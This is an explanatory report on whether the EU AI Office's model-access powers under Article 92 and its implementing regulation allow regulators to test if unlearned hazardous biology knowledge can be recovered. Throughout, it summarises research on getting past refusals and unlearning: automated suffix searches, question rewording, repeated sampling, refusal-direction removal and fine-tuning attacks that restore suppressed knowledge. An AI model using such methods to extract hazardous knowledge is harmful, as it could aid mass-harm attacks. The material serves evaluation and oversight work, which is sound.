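# Can the EU's model-access powers test whether hazardous knowledge removed from an AI model can be recovered by fine-tuning?

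## What does it mean to say that hazardous knowledge has been removed from a model?

In AI safety, hazardous knowledge is information that would help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Companies that develop large AI models sometimes try to keep such knowledge out of them. They can use unlearning, which changes a finished model so that it no longer shows the knowledge, or data filtering, which leaves hazardous text out of the training data. A company that has done either may then make a removal claim, a statement that its model lacks the knowledge.

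In the European Union, such a claim would go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and a provider is the company or body that develops one and places it on the EU market. The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable ones, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Article 92 of the Act, with an implementing regulation in force since August 2026, lets the Commission evaluate these models itself.

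The AI Office might have to check a removal claim because other decisions can depend on it. Developers have sometimes cited data filtering as a reason they could safely publish a model for anyone to download, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot filtered hacking material out of the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Misuse in biology is also a practical concern. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News.

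### Weights, training and access

Suppose a provider tells the AI Office that its language model no longer knows dual-use virology, meaning knowledge about viruses that is useful in medicine but could also help an attacker. A language model takes in text and produces text, and its weights, which are billions of numbers, determine what it produces from a given input. During training, software feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make later predictions more accurate. If the text includes enough virology papers, the model ends up answering virology questions correctly, which is all that "knows" means here.

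*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's knowledge as spread over many weights and entangled with other knowledge that uses the same weights. An official who received the complete file of weights therefore could not search it for virology, and the provider cannot simply delete the virology from it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of data. It changes the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it on any text they like. Most outsiders instead have API access, which lets them send inputs to a model on the provider's servers and receive its outputs without seeing or changing the weights. Some providers also run a fine-tuning service, where an outsider supplies the training data and the provider does the training and keeps the weights.

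### Four reasons for a failed answer

An official with API access now asks the provider's model how laboratories reconstruct viruses, and gets nothing useful back. There are four possible reasons.

The provider may have put a filter around the model, which is a separate program that reads the user's question or the model's reply and blocks the exchange if it detects a forbidden topic. The model may still have written a full and correct answer that the filter blocked.

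A model may also refuse to answer because its provider has trained it to decline questions of this kind, so a refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave a model called Yi-34B one hazardous biology question and one hazardous hacking question, and it refused both. They then ran an automated search for a string of characters to add to each question, which took fewer than 50 steps to find strings that made the model answer.

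A third possibility is that unlearning has suppressed the knowledge, so that the model fails even when it tries to answer. Li and colleagues repeated their search on a version of Yi-34B that had undergone unlearning. After 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing, the model still produced gibberish. They tested only two questions, but the result clearly differs from a refusal.

Finally, the model may never have learned the material, because the provider filtered it out of the training data or because the data never contained it.

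A claim that a model cannot do something is about what it could do without filters and refusals. A person who downloads a model's weights gets no filter, and Li and colleagues' search showed that the right input can get past a refusal. The provider's statement about virology could be true only if the model has unlearned the knowledge or the training data never contained it. The official cannot tell from one failed answer whether the cause is a filter, a refusal, unlearning or missing training data, and a commercial product may well combine several of these.

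### How unlearning works, and why knowledge may come back

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text. The "forget set" contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on dual-use virology, and the "retain set" contains ordinary text. The provider then trains the model further to worsen its performance on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set. The simplest version, called gradient ascent, adjusts the model's weights so that its predictions on the forget set get worse.

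Li and colleagues' method, CUT, works on the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it reads. They first recorded how this activity differs between a prompt that casts the model as a novice in some field and a prompt that casts it as an expert. Then they trained the model so that hazardous text would produce activity shifted towards the novice's, with a penalty for any change in the activity that ordinary text produces. The quantity that training minimises is

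L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget measures how far the model still is from the novice-like activity on the forget set, L_retain measures how far it has drifted from the original model on the retain set, and α sets the balance between the two.

Neither term requires that the knowledge be gone. Training stops once hazardous text no longer produces the old activity, and a small change that diverts the activity can achieve this while leaving most of what the model learned in place. Two studies suggest that this happens. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that existing methods mostly alter the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and that further training reverses these changes most easily. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers worked out the direction in which unlearning had shifted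 the model's internal activity, then counteracted that shift while the model was running. This restored over half of the lost performance on the English forget set without retraining.

Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answers from the internal activity of their unlearned models. The probes did barely better than chance, which they took as a sign that CUT does more than hide the knowledge. But the same paper reports that fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the cybersecurity knowledge that CUT had suppressed, so the probes evidently missed something that further training could recover. Shankar and colleagues surveyed the main families of unlearning methods up to mid-2026 and concluded that none achieves true forgetting, by which they mean producing a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set.

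### How data filtering differs

Data filtering happens before training, so there is no learned knowledge to suppress. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the data in two stages and then trained models from scratch on what was left. The first stage flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The second used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to discard. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training took, but a provider that wants to filter the data for a model it has already trained must start the training again.

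Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is a stronger form of removal than unlearning it afterwards, but it also has limits. The provider has to decide which documents count as dual-use virology, and a model can combine facts from documents that look harmless on their own. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of high-school chemistry, which can be used to work out formulas for toxic molecules. A filtered model can also use hazardous text that a user includes in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from learning the material later. The AI Security Institute tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of language and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily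 durable against fine-tuning.

### WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

To test whether removal has worked, researchers need questions about dangerous biology that are safe to publish. They usually use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Dual-use virology is one of its six categories. The questions cover knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or a step towards it, and experts took out any they judged sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the withdrawn biology questions as a private check. Their models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that scores on the public questions reflect knowledge of the more sensitive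 material.

CUT lowered the model Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its score on that test's virology questions, which cover ordinary textbook material, fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the damage was less selective than the overall score suggests.

The test has known weaknesses. Its multiple-choice questions measure whether a model can pick out a fact. Li and colleagues acknowledge that making a weapon takes much more than facts, and that a model with a high score may still be unable to put the steps together. Some questions can also be answered without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and that three language models all picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. They recommend a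 reduced set of 868 questions.

Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would want, but this inference holds only if nothing is suppressing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model, which had seen very little of the relevant text, still scored 39.9% on the full WMDP-Bio test and 34.7% on the reduced version. Models that they had instead treated after training, with a technique that scrambles the processing of hazardous text, scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice questions, which made them appear to know less. However, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning for far longer, so an AI Office official who ranked the models by their WMDP-Bio scores before fine-tuning would have put them in the wrong order.

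### Two meanings of a removal claim

The provider's statement about virology could therefore mean either that users cannot get the knowledge out of the product or that the weights no longer contain it. Bogen and colleagues make a similar distinction between suppressing a model's outputs and removing information from the model. They warn that researchers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model, even though a model is not the same as its outputs.

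Which meaning of "removed" matters depends on who can access the weights. If the provider keeps them on secure servers and lets nobody fine-tune the model, public safety may require only that the product not reveal the hazardous knowledge, and filters and refusals can help ensure that. If the provider publishes the weights or someone steals them, those protections are easy to disable, so the knowledge must be gone from the weights themselves. A fine-tuning service falls between these cases because customers can change the model's behaviour, but the provider can still screen what they submit.

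An input-only test, which varies the model's inputs but leaves its weights and internal activity unchanged, gives direct evidence about the claim about the product. The natural way to test the claim about the weights is a recovery test, in which the tester fine-tunes a copy of the model and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns and how much fine-tuning that takes.

Fine-tuning on virology papers can teach virology to a model that never learned any, so a higher score afterwards does not by itself show that the knowledge was still in the model. The tester also needs results from two other models. The pre-removal version, which is the same model before unlearning, shows how much knowledge there was to recover. A reference model, a comparable model known never to have learned the material, shows how fast a model can learn it from the same papers. If the provider's model returns to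 its old score much faster than the reference model reaches that score, its weights probably still held the virology.

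## What access can the European Commission demand?

To run a recovery test on the virology claim, the AI Office would need a copy of the model's weights that it can change, computers that can train the model, and two other models for comparison. Article 92 of the AI Act and Article 2 of the implementing regulation determine what it can get from the provider. Article 92 describes the access in one sentence, and Article 2 lists the forms it can take.

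Under Article 88 of the Act, only the Commission can enforce these providers' duties, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers but cannot use them themselves. Under Article 92, the AI Office conducts the evaluation and the Commission requests the access. This split makes little practical difference because the Office is part of the Commission.

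### The request for documents

The AI Office would normally start by requesting documents. According to *Article 91*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require providers to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. On the virology claim, it could ask which unlearning method the provider used, what the forget set contained, and how the model scored on WMDP-Bio before and after. It could also ask whether the provider has tried to recover the knowledge by fine-tuning, and whether it still has the pre-removal version.

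A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information the Commission wants and a deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can have its lawyers reply, but it remains fully responsible for what they submit.

A provider that has tested its model only with prompts can truthfully report a WMDP-Bio score close to chance, even though fine-tuning might restore the removed knowledge. The provider's documents would then not show whether the knowledge can be recovered, and the AI Office would have a reason to examine the model itself.

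### When the Commission may evaluate a model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose AI model to assess whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information the Office gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks at EU level.

The systemic-risk ground applies "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. A qualified alert is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and it must describe the relevant facts. The words "in particular" mean that the AI Office can also act without an alert. This ground does not require a request for documents to have failed first. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked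 the Commission to make model access a last resort in all cases, but the implementing regulation contains no such rule.

The systemic-risk ground directly covers a doubtful claim that biological-weapons knowledge has been removed from a model with systemic risk, because the AI Office would be investigating whether the model is dangerous. The compliance ground could also apply if the provider relies on the removal to show that it has met its duty to mitigate systemic risks. For a less capable model, only the compliance ground is available, and the AI Office would have to connect the claim to one of the provider's duties. That could be difficult, because those duties mostly concern documentation and copyright.

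On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, but Article 92 does not require the Board's consent. The Commission may then appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access. The provider must then supply what the Commission requested. Before sending the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk, but the provider cannot insist on one. A dialogue would be sensible before a recovery test, because the AI Office can't write a precise request without knowing which versions of the model exist and what tools the provider has for fine-tuning them.

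### When the powers began

The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026. Under Article 113 of the Act, the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025, but the powers in Articles 88 to 94 and the fines for these providers did not yet apply. The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

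Under Article 111(3), a provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply with its obligations. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) describes this as a delay in the Commission's enforcement powers over those models. But Article 111(3) mentions only the provider's obligations, so the AI Office could argue that it may already investigate systemic risk in an older model. The provider could reply that giving access is one of the obligations that the Act postpones. This dispute does not arise for a model that first reached the EU market in 2026.

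The EU amended the AI Act the same summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, so it is worth checking whether it also changed the rules on model access.

The amendments to the AI Act did not change Articles 88 to 94 or Article 101, on fines. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95, or between Articles 99 and 111. The European Commission's online edition marks amended passages, and it shows no such marks in Articles 91 and 92. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June. The amendments to Articles 111 and 113 do not affect the dates given above.

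The Omnibus added separate powers in Article 75a, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. These powers cover AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, including most that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office can order the company to provide access to the system and explain it. This could help the Office check whether users can get virology knowledge from the product. To check a claim about the weights, it still has to rely on Article 92.

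### Why source code is not enough

Article 92(3) lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, although a recovery test depends on them.

The source code determines which calculations the computer performs on the input, and in what order. It loads the weights from a separate file. Training does not change the code, so whatever the model has learned about virology is in the weights.

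An official who received only the source code could run the program with random numbers in place of the weights, but it would produce gibberish. To get a working model, the official would have to repeat the provider's training run with the provider's data and comparable computing power. The result would be a new model with different weights, so fine-tuning it would not show how much virology remains in the model the provider has put on the market.

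The provider's code has uses in a recovery test. The tester needs a program that can load and train the weights, and for an unpublished model the provider's code may be the only program that works. The code could also show how the provider carried out the unlearning.

Article 92(3) could also cover weights, because the word "including" makes source code one example of the means that the Commission can request. It also sets no conditions on access to source code like those in Article 74(13). Under Article 74(13), authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems can get source code only if they need it to assess the system and have found that tests based on the provider's data and documents are not enough.

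### What the implementing regulation adds

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* expands the one sentence in Article 92(3) into four paragraphs. When the Commission requests access, it must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the time limit, so an official could not just write to a provider and ask for "full access".

The decision may also set minimum technical requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model replies) and throughput (how much text it can process in a given time). These requirements matter even for an input-only test, because a provider could slow the model's replies enough to make a long automated search, like the one on the unlearned Yi-34B model, impractical.

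The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A general rule in Article 78(2) of the Act also limits authorities to data that is strictly necessary for their task. The Commission would therefore have to explain why it needs the weights to check a particular claim. If the claim is about what remains in the weights, the Commission could argue that prompting is too limited a test.

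Article 2(2) lists what the access may include, starting with APIs, internal access, source code and weights. The regulation does not define "internal access", but the term probably means using the model through the provider's own tools, perhaps without the filters that customers face. Access to the hosting infrastructure means access to the servers that run the model, which could matter if the provider refuses to let the weights leave its premises. However, running a model takes less memory than training it, so those servers may not be suitable for fine-tuning.

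The Commission may also get access to inspect and modify the "system state during interaction with the model". The regulation does not define this phrase either. It could cover the instructions and settings the provider runs the model with, and the model's internal activity while it processes an input. On that reading, the AI Office could repeat the experiment in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, where researchers counteracted the effect of unlearning while the model was running. Fine-tuning fits the phrase less well, because the weights normally stay fixed while someone interacts with the model.

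The Commission's access "may include but is not limited to" every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. At an AI company, these levels range from chatting with a model to retraining it, and the Commission can request the highest.

The provider must also ensure that the access has no technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A strict daily limit on questions could be such a constraint, as could a filter that blocks every question about viruses. The AI Office could object on the same grounds if a provider supplied the weights in a form that nobody could train, but only if fine-tuning counts as part of an appropriate evaluation. The provider must give access without undue delay, and to all elements of the model that are necessary for the evaluation.

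### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission was already preparing the regulation in late 2025, as Bertuzzi reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (2025). It published a draft, Ares(2026)2709234, on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The draft already included weights in the access the Commission could demand, according to the summary in Bertuzzi's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (2026), published the day after the draft.

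CCIA Europe, an industry group, called the access in the draft unlimited and disproportionate, and wanted APIs to be the preferred method. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the draft's list on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Uuk argued that API tests can miss systemic risks, and that naming weights explicitly would make long court battles over access less likely.

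The Commission kept every item and changed some of the surrounding wording. The draft, as PPC Land quoted it, required a decision to specify "the technical means, components, and conditions" of access. The final text adds tools and the time limit. CCIA Europe had asked for the time limit to appear in this article.

The item on system state also changed. The draft referred to "system state interaction with the model", which is hard to understand. The final version refers to the state "during interaction", which is clearer but also ties the item to when the model is running.

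The final wording on employee access is broader than the draft's, which listed all levels of employee access as its last item. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that this standard would differ between providers and proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. The Commission kept employee access, moved it to a separate sentence, and added that access is not limited to what employees have. The final text also requires access to be appropriate to the objectives, which is close to the association's proposal but omits the word "necessary".

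Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* says the draft required providers to give access in a timely and effective manner. The final text instead requires access "without undue delay" and within the time limit set in the decision. It also includes a ban on constraints that materially impede the evaluation and an option to set minimum technical requirements. Neither Digital Watch nor PPC Land mentions these two provisions, so the Commission probably added them after the consultation. Both would help a tester whose provider is slow or uncooperative.

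Uuk asked the Commission to clarify that it can access versions of a model from before the provider applied safety measures, as well as the version with safeguards. These would include the version from before unlearning. The final Article 2 does not mention earlier versions.

### Which items a recovery test needs

The table compares the list in Article 2(2) with what a tester would need to fine-tune the provider's model and interpret the result.

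| Item | Named in Article 2(2)? | What it gives the tester | Does a recovery test need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Yes | The model's outputs for chosen inputs | Useful for scoring the model before fine-tuning, but not sufficient |
| Internal access | Yes, without a definition | Probably the provider's own tools | Helpful if it includes earlier versions of the model |
| Source code | Yes | The programs that run and train the model | In part, since some program must load and train the weights |
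| Weights | Yes | The trained model itself | Yes, unless the provider does the training |
| Hosting infrastructure | Yes | The servers on which the model runs | Only if the weights stay with the provider |
| System state during interaction | Yes, without a definition | Probably the model's settings and internal activity while it runs | No |
| Employee-level access | Yes | Whatever the provider's staff can do | Could cover the whole test if staff can fine-tune the model |
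| Fine-tuning | No | A changed copy of the model | Yes |
| Pre-removal version | No | The model as it was before unlearning | Yes, for a claim about unlearning |
| Reference model | No | A model that never learned the material | Yes |

Fine-tuning does not appear in Article 92 or the implementing regulation. The Commission can request the weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers is technically able to fine-tune them. But Article 2(2) provides for access to "inspect and modify" the system state and only for "access" to the weights, so a provider could argue that the Commission may study the weights but not change them. Employee-level access offers another route, because some employees of model developers fine-tune models as part of their ordinary work.

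Access to the comparison models is a separate problem, because Article 92(3) covers access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which is the model under evaluation. A reference model is a different model, so the AI Office could most simply choose one whose weights are already public. The pre-removal version is harder to replace. The AI Office could argue that it is an earlier state of the same model and therefore one of the elements necessary for the evaluation, but the provider could argue that it is a separate model that was never put on the market.

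The provider may also have deleted the pre-removal version of the model. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can order a company to keep data and documents about an AI system if the Office needs them to assess compliance. Articles 91 and 92 don't give it a similar power for models. If the AI Office wants to compare a model with its pre-removal version, it would be wise to ask about that version early, in the structured dialogue or the first request for documents.

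## What can testing through an API show about removed knowledge?

API access comes first in Article 2(2)'s list, and it is the easiest kind for a provider to grant because the weights stay on its servers. If the AI Office uses it to ask the provider's model about dual-use virology and gets correct, detailed answers, the removal claim is false. Failing to get such answers doesn't show that the claim is true, because a different input might still have produced them.

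*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of such a test as a lower bound, meaning that the model can behave at least as badly as the worst behaviour testers find. More searching can raise the bound, but testers can't try every prompt. There are more possible prompts of just 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. A WMDP-Bio score of 28% therefore shows that the model can score at least 28%, but it doesn't establish the most the model can score, which is what a removal claim is about.

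### What a tester can change

The simplest change a tester can make is to reword the question. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then used four unlearning methods to remove the facts about two of those authors. On a standard measure, several of the resulting models behaved almost like a model that had never seen those facts. A second language model then rewrote each question, for example as a role-play or a text to complete, and tried again when an attempt failed. Depending on the unlearning method, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the replies leaked the facts, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. These percentages are rough, because a third model classified the replies as leaks or not, and it matched a human check in only seven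 cases out of ten.

Translation worked much less well. When Gupta and colleagues asked the same questions in seven other languages, they measured leakage of only 2.95%. On biology questions, Che and colleagues had no success with translation or with prompts that put many worked examples before the real question. A tester who had tried only translation would have concluded that the TOFU models no longer contained knowledge of the two authors.

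A tester can also ask the same question many times. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it can either take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Researchers usually score unlearned models the first way, while many products use the second. If one reply reveals the answer with probability p, and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of k replies reveals it is

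1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, a single attempt will almost always fail, but 128 attempts will succeed 72% of the time.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) drew 200 replies per question from unlearned models. One had undergone RMU, a method from Li and colleagues that resembles CUT but pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text in a random direction. When sampling was highly random, this model's written answers to WMDP-Bio questions leaked more as the number of replies grew, but with low randomness they leaked almost nothing. The AI Office would therefore need control over the sampling settings and permission to send a great many questions. It can also use the formula to interpret a failure to recover knowledge. If 300 replies to a prompt contain no correct answer, the Office can be about 95% confident that p is below 1% for that prompt, but not for others.

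Some APIs return token probabilities along with the text, so the tester can read the probability of a short answer directly. For a multiple-choice question, the tester can just compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, which gives a score even if the model would have written a refusal. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) note in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that other commercial APIs return only text, so the Commission would be wise to name token probabilities in its access decision.

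### When a correct answer is weak evidence

A correct answer refutes the claim of removal only if the knowledge came from the model. On a question with four options, the answer may be a guess, and repeated attempts make a correct guess more likely. A model that picks at random has a 90% chance of choosing the right option at least once in eight tries.

Asking for written answers reduces the problem but does not remove it. Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested a model retrained without the TOFU facts that the other models were meant to forget, so it had none of those facts to leak. Its measured leakage still rose from 16.9% with one reply to 62.2% with 128 replies, presumably because some answers are easy to get right by chance. For a model treated with NPO, an unlearning method that penalises the forgotten answers, leakage rose from 20.6% to 74.5%. Most of that 74.5% is therefore not evidence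 of remaining knowledge, but a tester without the retrained model could not have known this.

The prompt can also supply the answer. Earlier research raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55% by searching for a 100-token string to put in front of every question. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that recording the right option for 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits, while a string of that length can hold about 1,500. The string therefore has room for the answers, although this doesn't prove that it contains them.

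They then trained a small model until it had memorised the test, used it to search for a string, and gave that string to the original model, which had not memorised the test. The original model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Scores also depended on how the answer was taken. Under this kind of attack, they measured 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as the answer, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. A detailed written answer to a question in ordinary words therefore gives an official much better evidence than a multiple-choice score obtained with a computer-generated string.

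Low scores also need a comparison. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) studied the deletion of individual records from fine-tuned models. A common test measures how well one can tell the deleted records from records the model never saw, and researchers read a result near 0.5 as forgetting. When they retrained models without the deleted records, the result should have been 0.5. On one combination of benchmark and model it was 0.257, apparently because the two groups of records differed in other ways. With better-matched records it was 0.523.

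The same caution applies to a WMDP-Bio score near 25%. O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model still scored 39.9%, so a model that scores 26% may be doing worse than it would if it simply lacked the knowledge, which would suggest suppression.

### What filters and refusals hide

If the AI Office tests the ordinary product, a filter or a refusal may keep the test from revealing the model's knowledge. The provider can switch off a filter without changing the weights. Refusals are trained into the weights, so the provider would have to supply a version from before the refusal training or make a "helpful-only" version by fine-tuning the model to comply with every request. Che and colleagues used a public helpful-only model, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in a separate experiment on refusals.

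An API test would be much more informative on a version of the model without filters or refusals, because a failed answer would then suggest that the knowledge was unlearned or was never in the training data. The test would still give only a lower bound on the hazardous knowledge in the model.

The AI Office would have to check that this version has undergone the same unlearning as the product and differs only in its refusals. If the provider trained the model to refuse before applying unlearning, a version from before the refusal training has not undergone unlearning either. It would answer virology questions whether or not the removal had worked in the product.

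For some unlearning methods, it may be impossible to separate removal from refusal. Au and colleagues describe a prominent family of methods that teach the model to refuse questions about the forgotten material. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond forgetting* that methods like RMU can also steer an unlearned model towards refusing, depending on the direction they push its internal activity. If the provider used such a method and its helpful-only version answers the virology questions, then the unlearned model still had the knowledge and was refusing to share it.

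A forum post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, describes a way to test for recoverable knowledge. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. The tester removes that direction from the unlearned model and checks whether its WMDP-Bio score rises. The test is meaningful only if the tester can first find such a direction in that model. It also requires access to the model's internals, but the provider could remove the direction and offer the altered model through an API.

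### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

Che and colleagues measured the amount of removed knowledge that prompting fails to recover. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a published Meta model with 8 billion weights, using biology papers from the WMDP forget set. They saved eight versions of the model at different stages of each method and added one version published by another group, for a total of 65 models.

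The researchers attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the input. Each of these had to use one addition that worked with any question, so that it could not succeed by forcing the answer to a particular question. The other six, which the researchers call tampering attacks, changed the model itself: two altered its internal activity while it ran, one deleted the least important 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it.

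The best version made with representation rerouting shows the difference most clearly. This method trains the model so that hazardous text sends its internal activity in an unrelated direction. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.70 on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and 0.26 afterwards, which is almost what guessing would give. The best input attack raised the score to 0.28 and the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. To compare methods, one can express each result as a share of what unlearning took away:

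recovery = (score after attack − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

This is (0.28 − 0.26) / (0.70 − 0.26), or about 5%, for the input attack and (0.66 − 0.26) / (0.70 − 0.26), or about 91%, for the tampering attack. An official who could only send prompts would have seen scores barely above chance.

The table gives the same calculation for the best version from each method. The original score is 0.70 throughout.

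| Method | What it does | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Recovery by input | Recovery by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | Sends activity on hazardous text in an unrelated direction | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5% | 91% |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that is ignorant of the field | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 30% | 102% |
| RMU | Pushes activity on hazardous text in a random direction | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 18% | 70% |
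| RMU + LAT | Adds interference with the model's activity during RMU training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 18% | 84% |
| PB&J | Removes the parts of the activity that matter most for the forget set | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 3% | 85% |
| RepNoise | Makes activity on hazardous text resemble random noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2% | 88% |
| GradDiff | Worsens predictions on the forget set and protects those on the retain set | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 4% | 93% |
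| TAR | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% | 19% |

ELM's 102% means the attacked model scored slightly higher than the original, which is possible because an attack can also make a model better at taking the test. The best input attack raised the untreated Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.70 to 0.75, so a gain of a few points is poor evidence that knowledge has come back.

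Ranking the methods by input attacks can also give the wrong order. Input attacks recovered 18% from the RMU model and only 5% from the rerouted one, so rerouting looks safer. But tampering recovered 70% from the RMU model and 91% from the rerouted one. TAR is the only method in the table that held up against both kinds of attack, but it badly damaged the model's ability to write. On a test of written answers, the TAR model scored 0.12 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the original.

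Fine-tuning was especially effective. A single adjustment of the weights, based on 64 passages of harmless biology, raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. So little harmless text is unlikely to have taught a model that many answers. Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning took at most 16 adjustments and 128 passages, but their appendix lists some runs with 50 adjustments and 400 passages, which is still very little training. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* likewise reports that models whose accuracy suggests they have forgotten return to their original behaviour after minimal fine-tuning.

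The input attacks recovered far less in Che and colleagues' experiment than in Gupta and colleagues' experiment with the invented authors. One likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues rewrote each question separately and kept trying, while Che and colleagues used the same addition for all questions. The knowledge also differed, since the TOFU facts were narrow and had been added to the model recently. An AI Office test could also tailor its questions, so prompting may be able to recover more than the 5% found for rerouting.

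### What a plain API would allow

The column for input attacks also overstates what API testing can do, because it includes attacks that a tester could not run through an API. Two of the five attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, choose each token using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the model's output. A tester can compute gradients only with the weights. A third attack, BEAST, needs token probabilities. The other two need only text. In one, a second language model proposes additions to the prompt and improves them according to the target's score. The other is a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand.

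An official with a text-only API could therefore run only two of the five attacks as the study ran them. The official could partly get around this limit by developing a string on a model whose weights are public and then trying it on the provider's model. Che and colleagues also used strings developed on one model against others, but their models all came from the same original, so a string from a public model may work less well on an unrelated commercial one.

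### Using fine-tuning to predict what prompts can do

Fine-tuning is an obvious test for a model whose weights are public or might leak. Che and colleagues argue that it is also useful for a model that outsiders can use only through an API, because testers can't try prompts that nobody has invented yet. Engineers design buildings for loads well above those they expect, and fine-tuning could add a similar margin to model testing.

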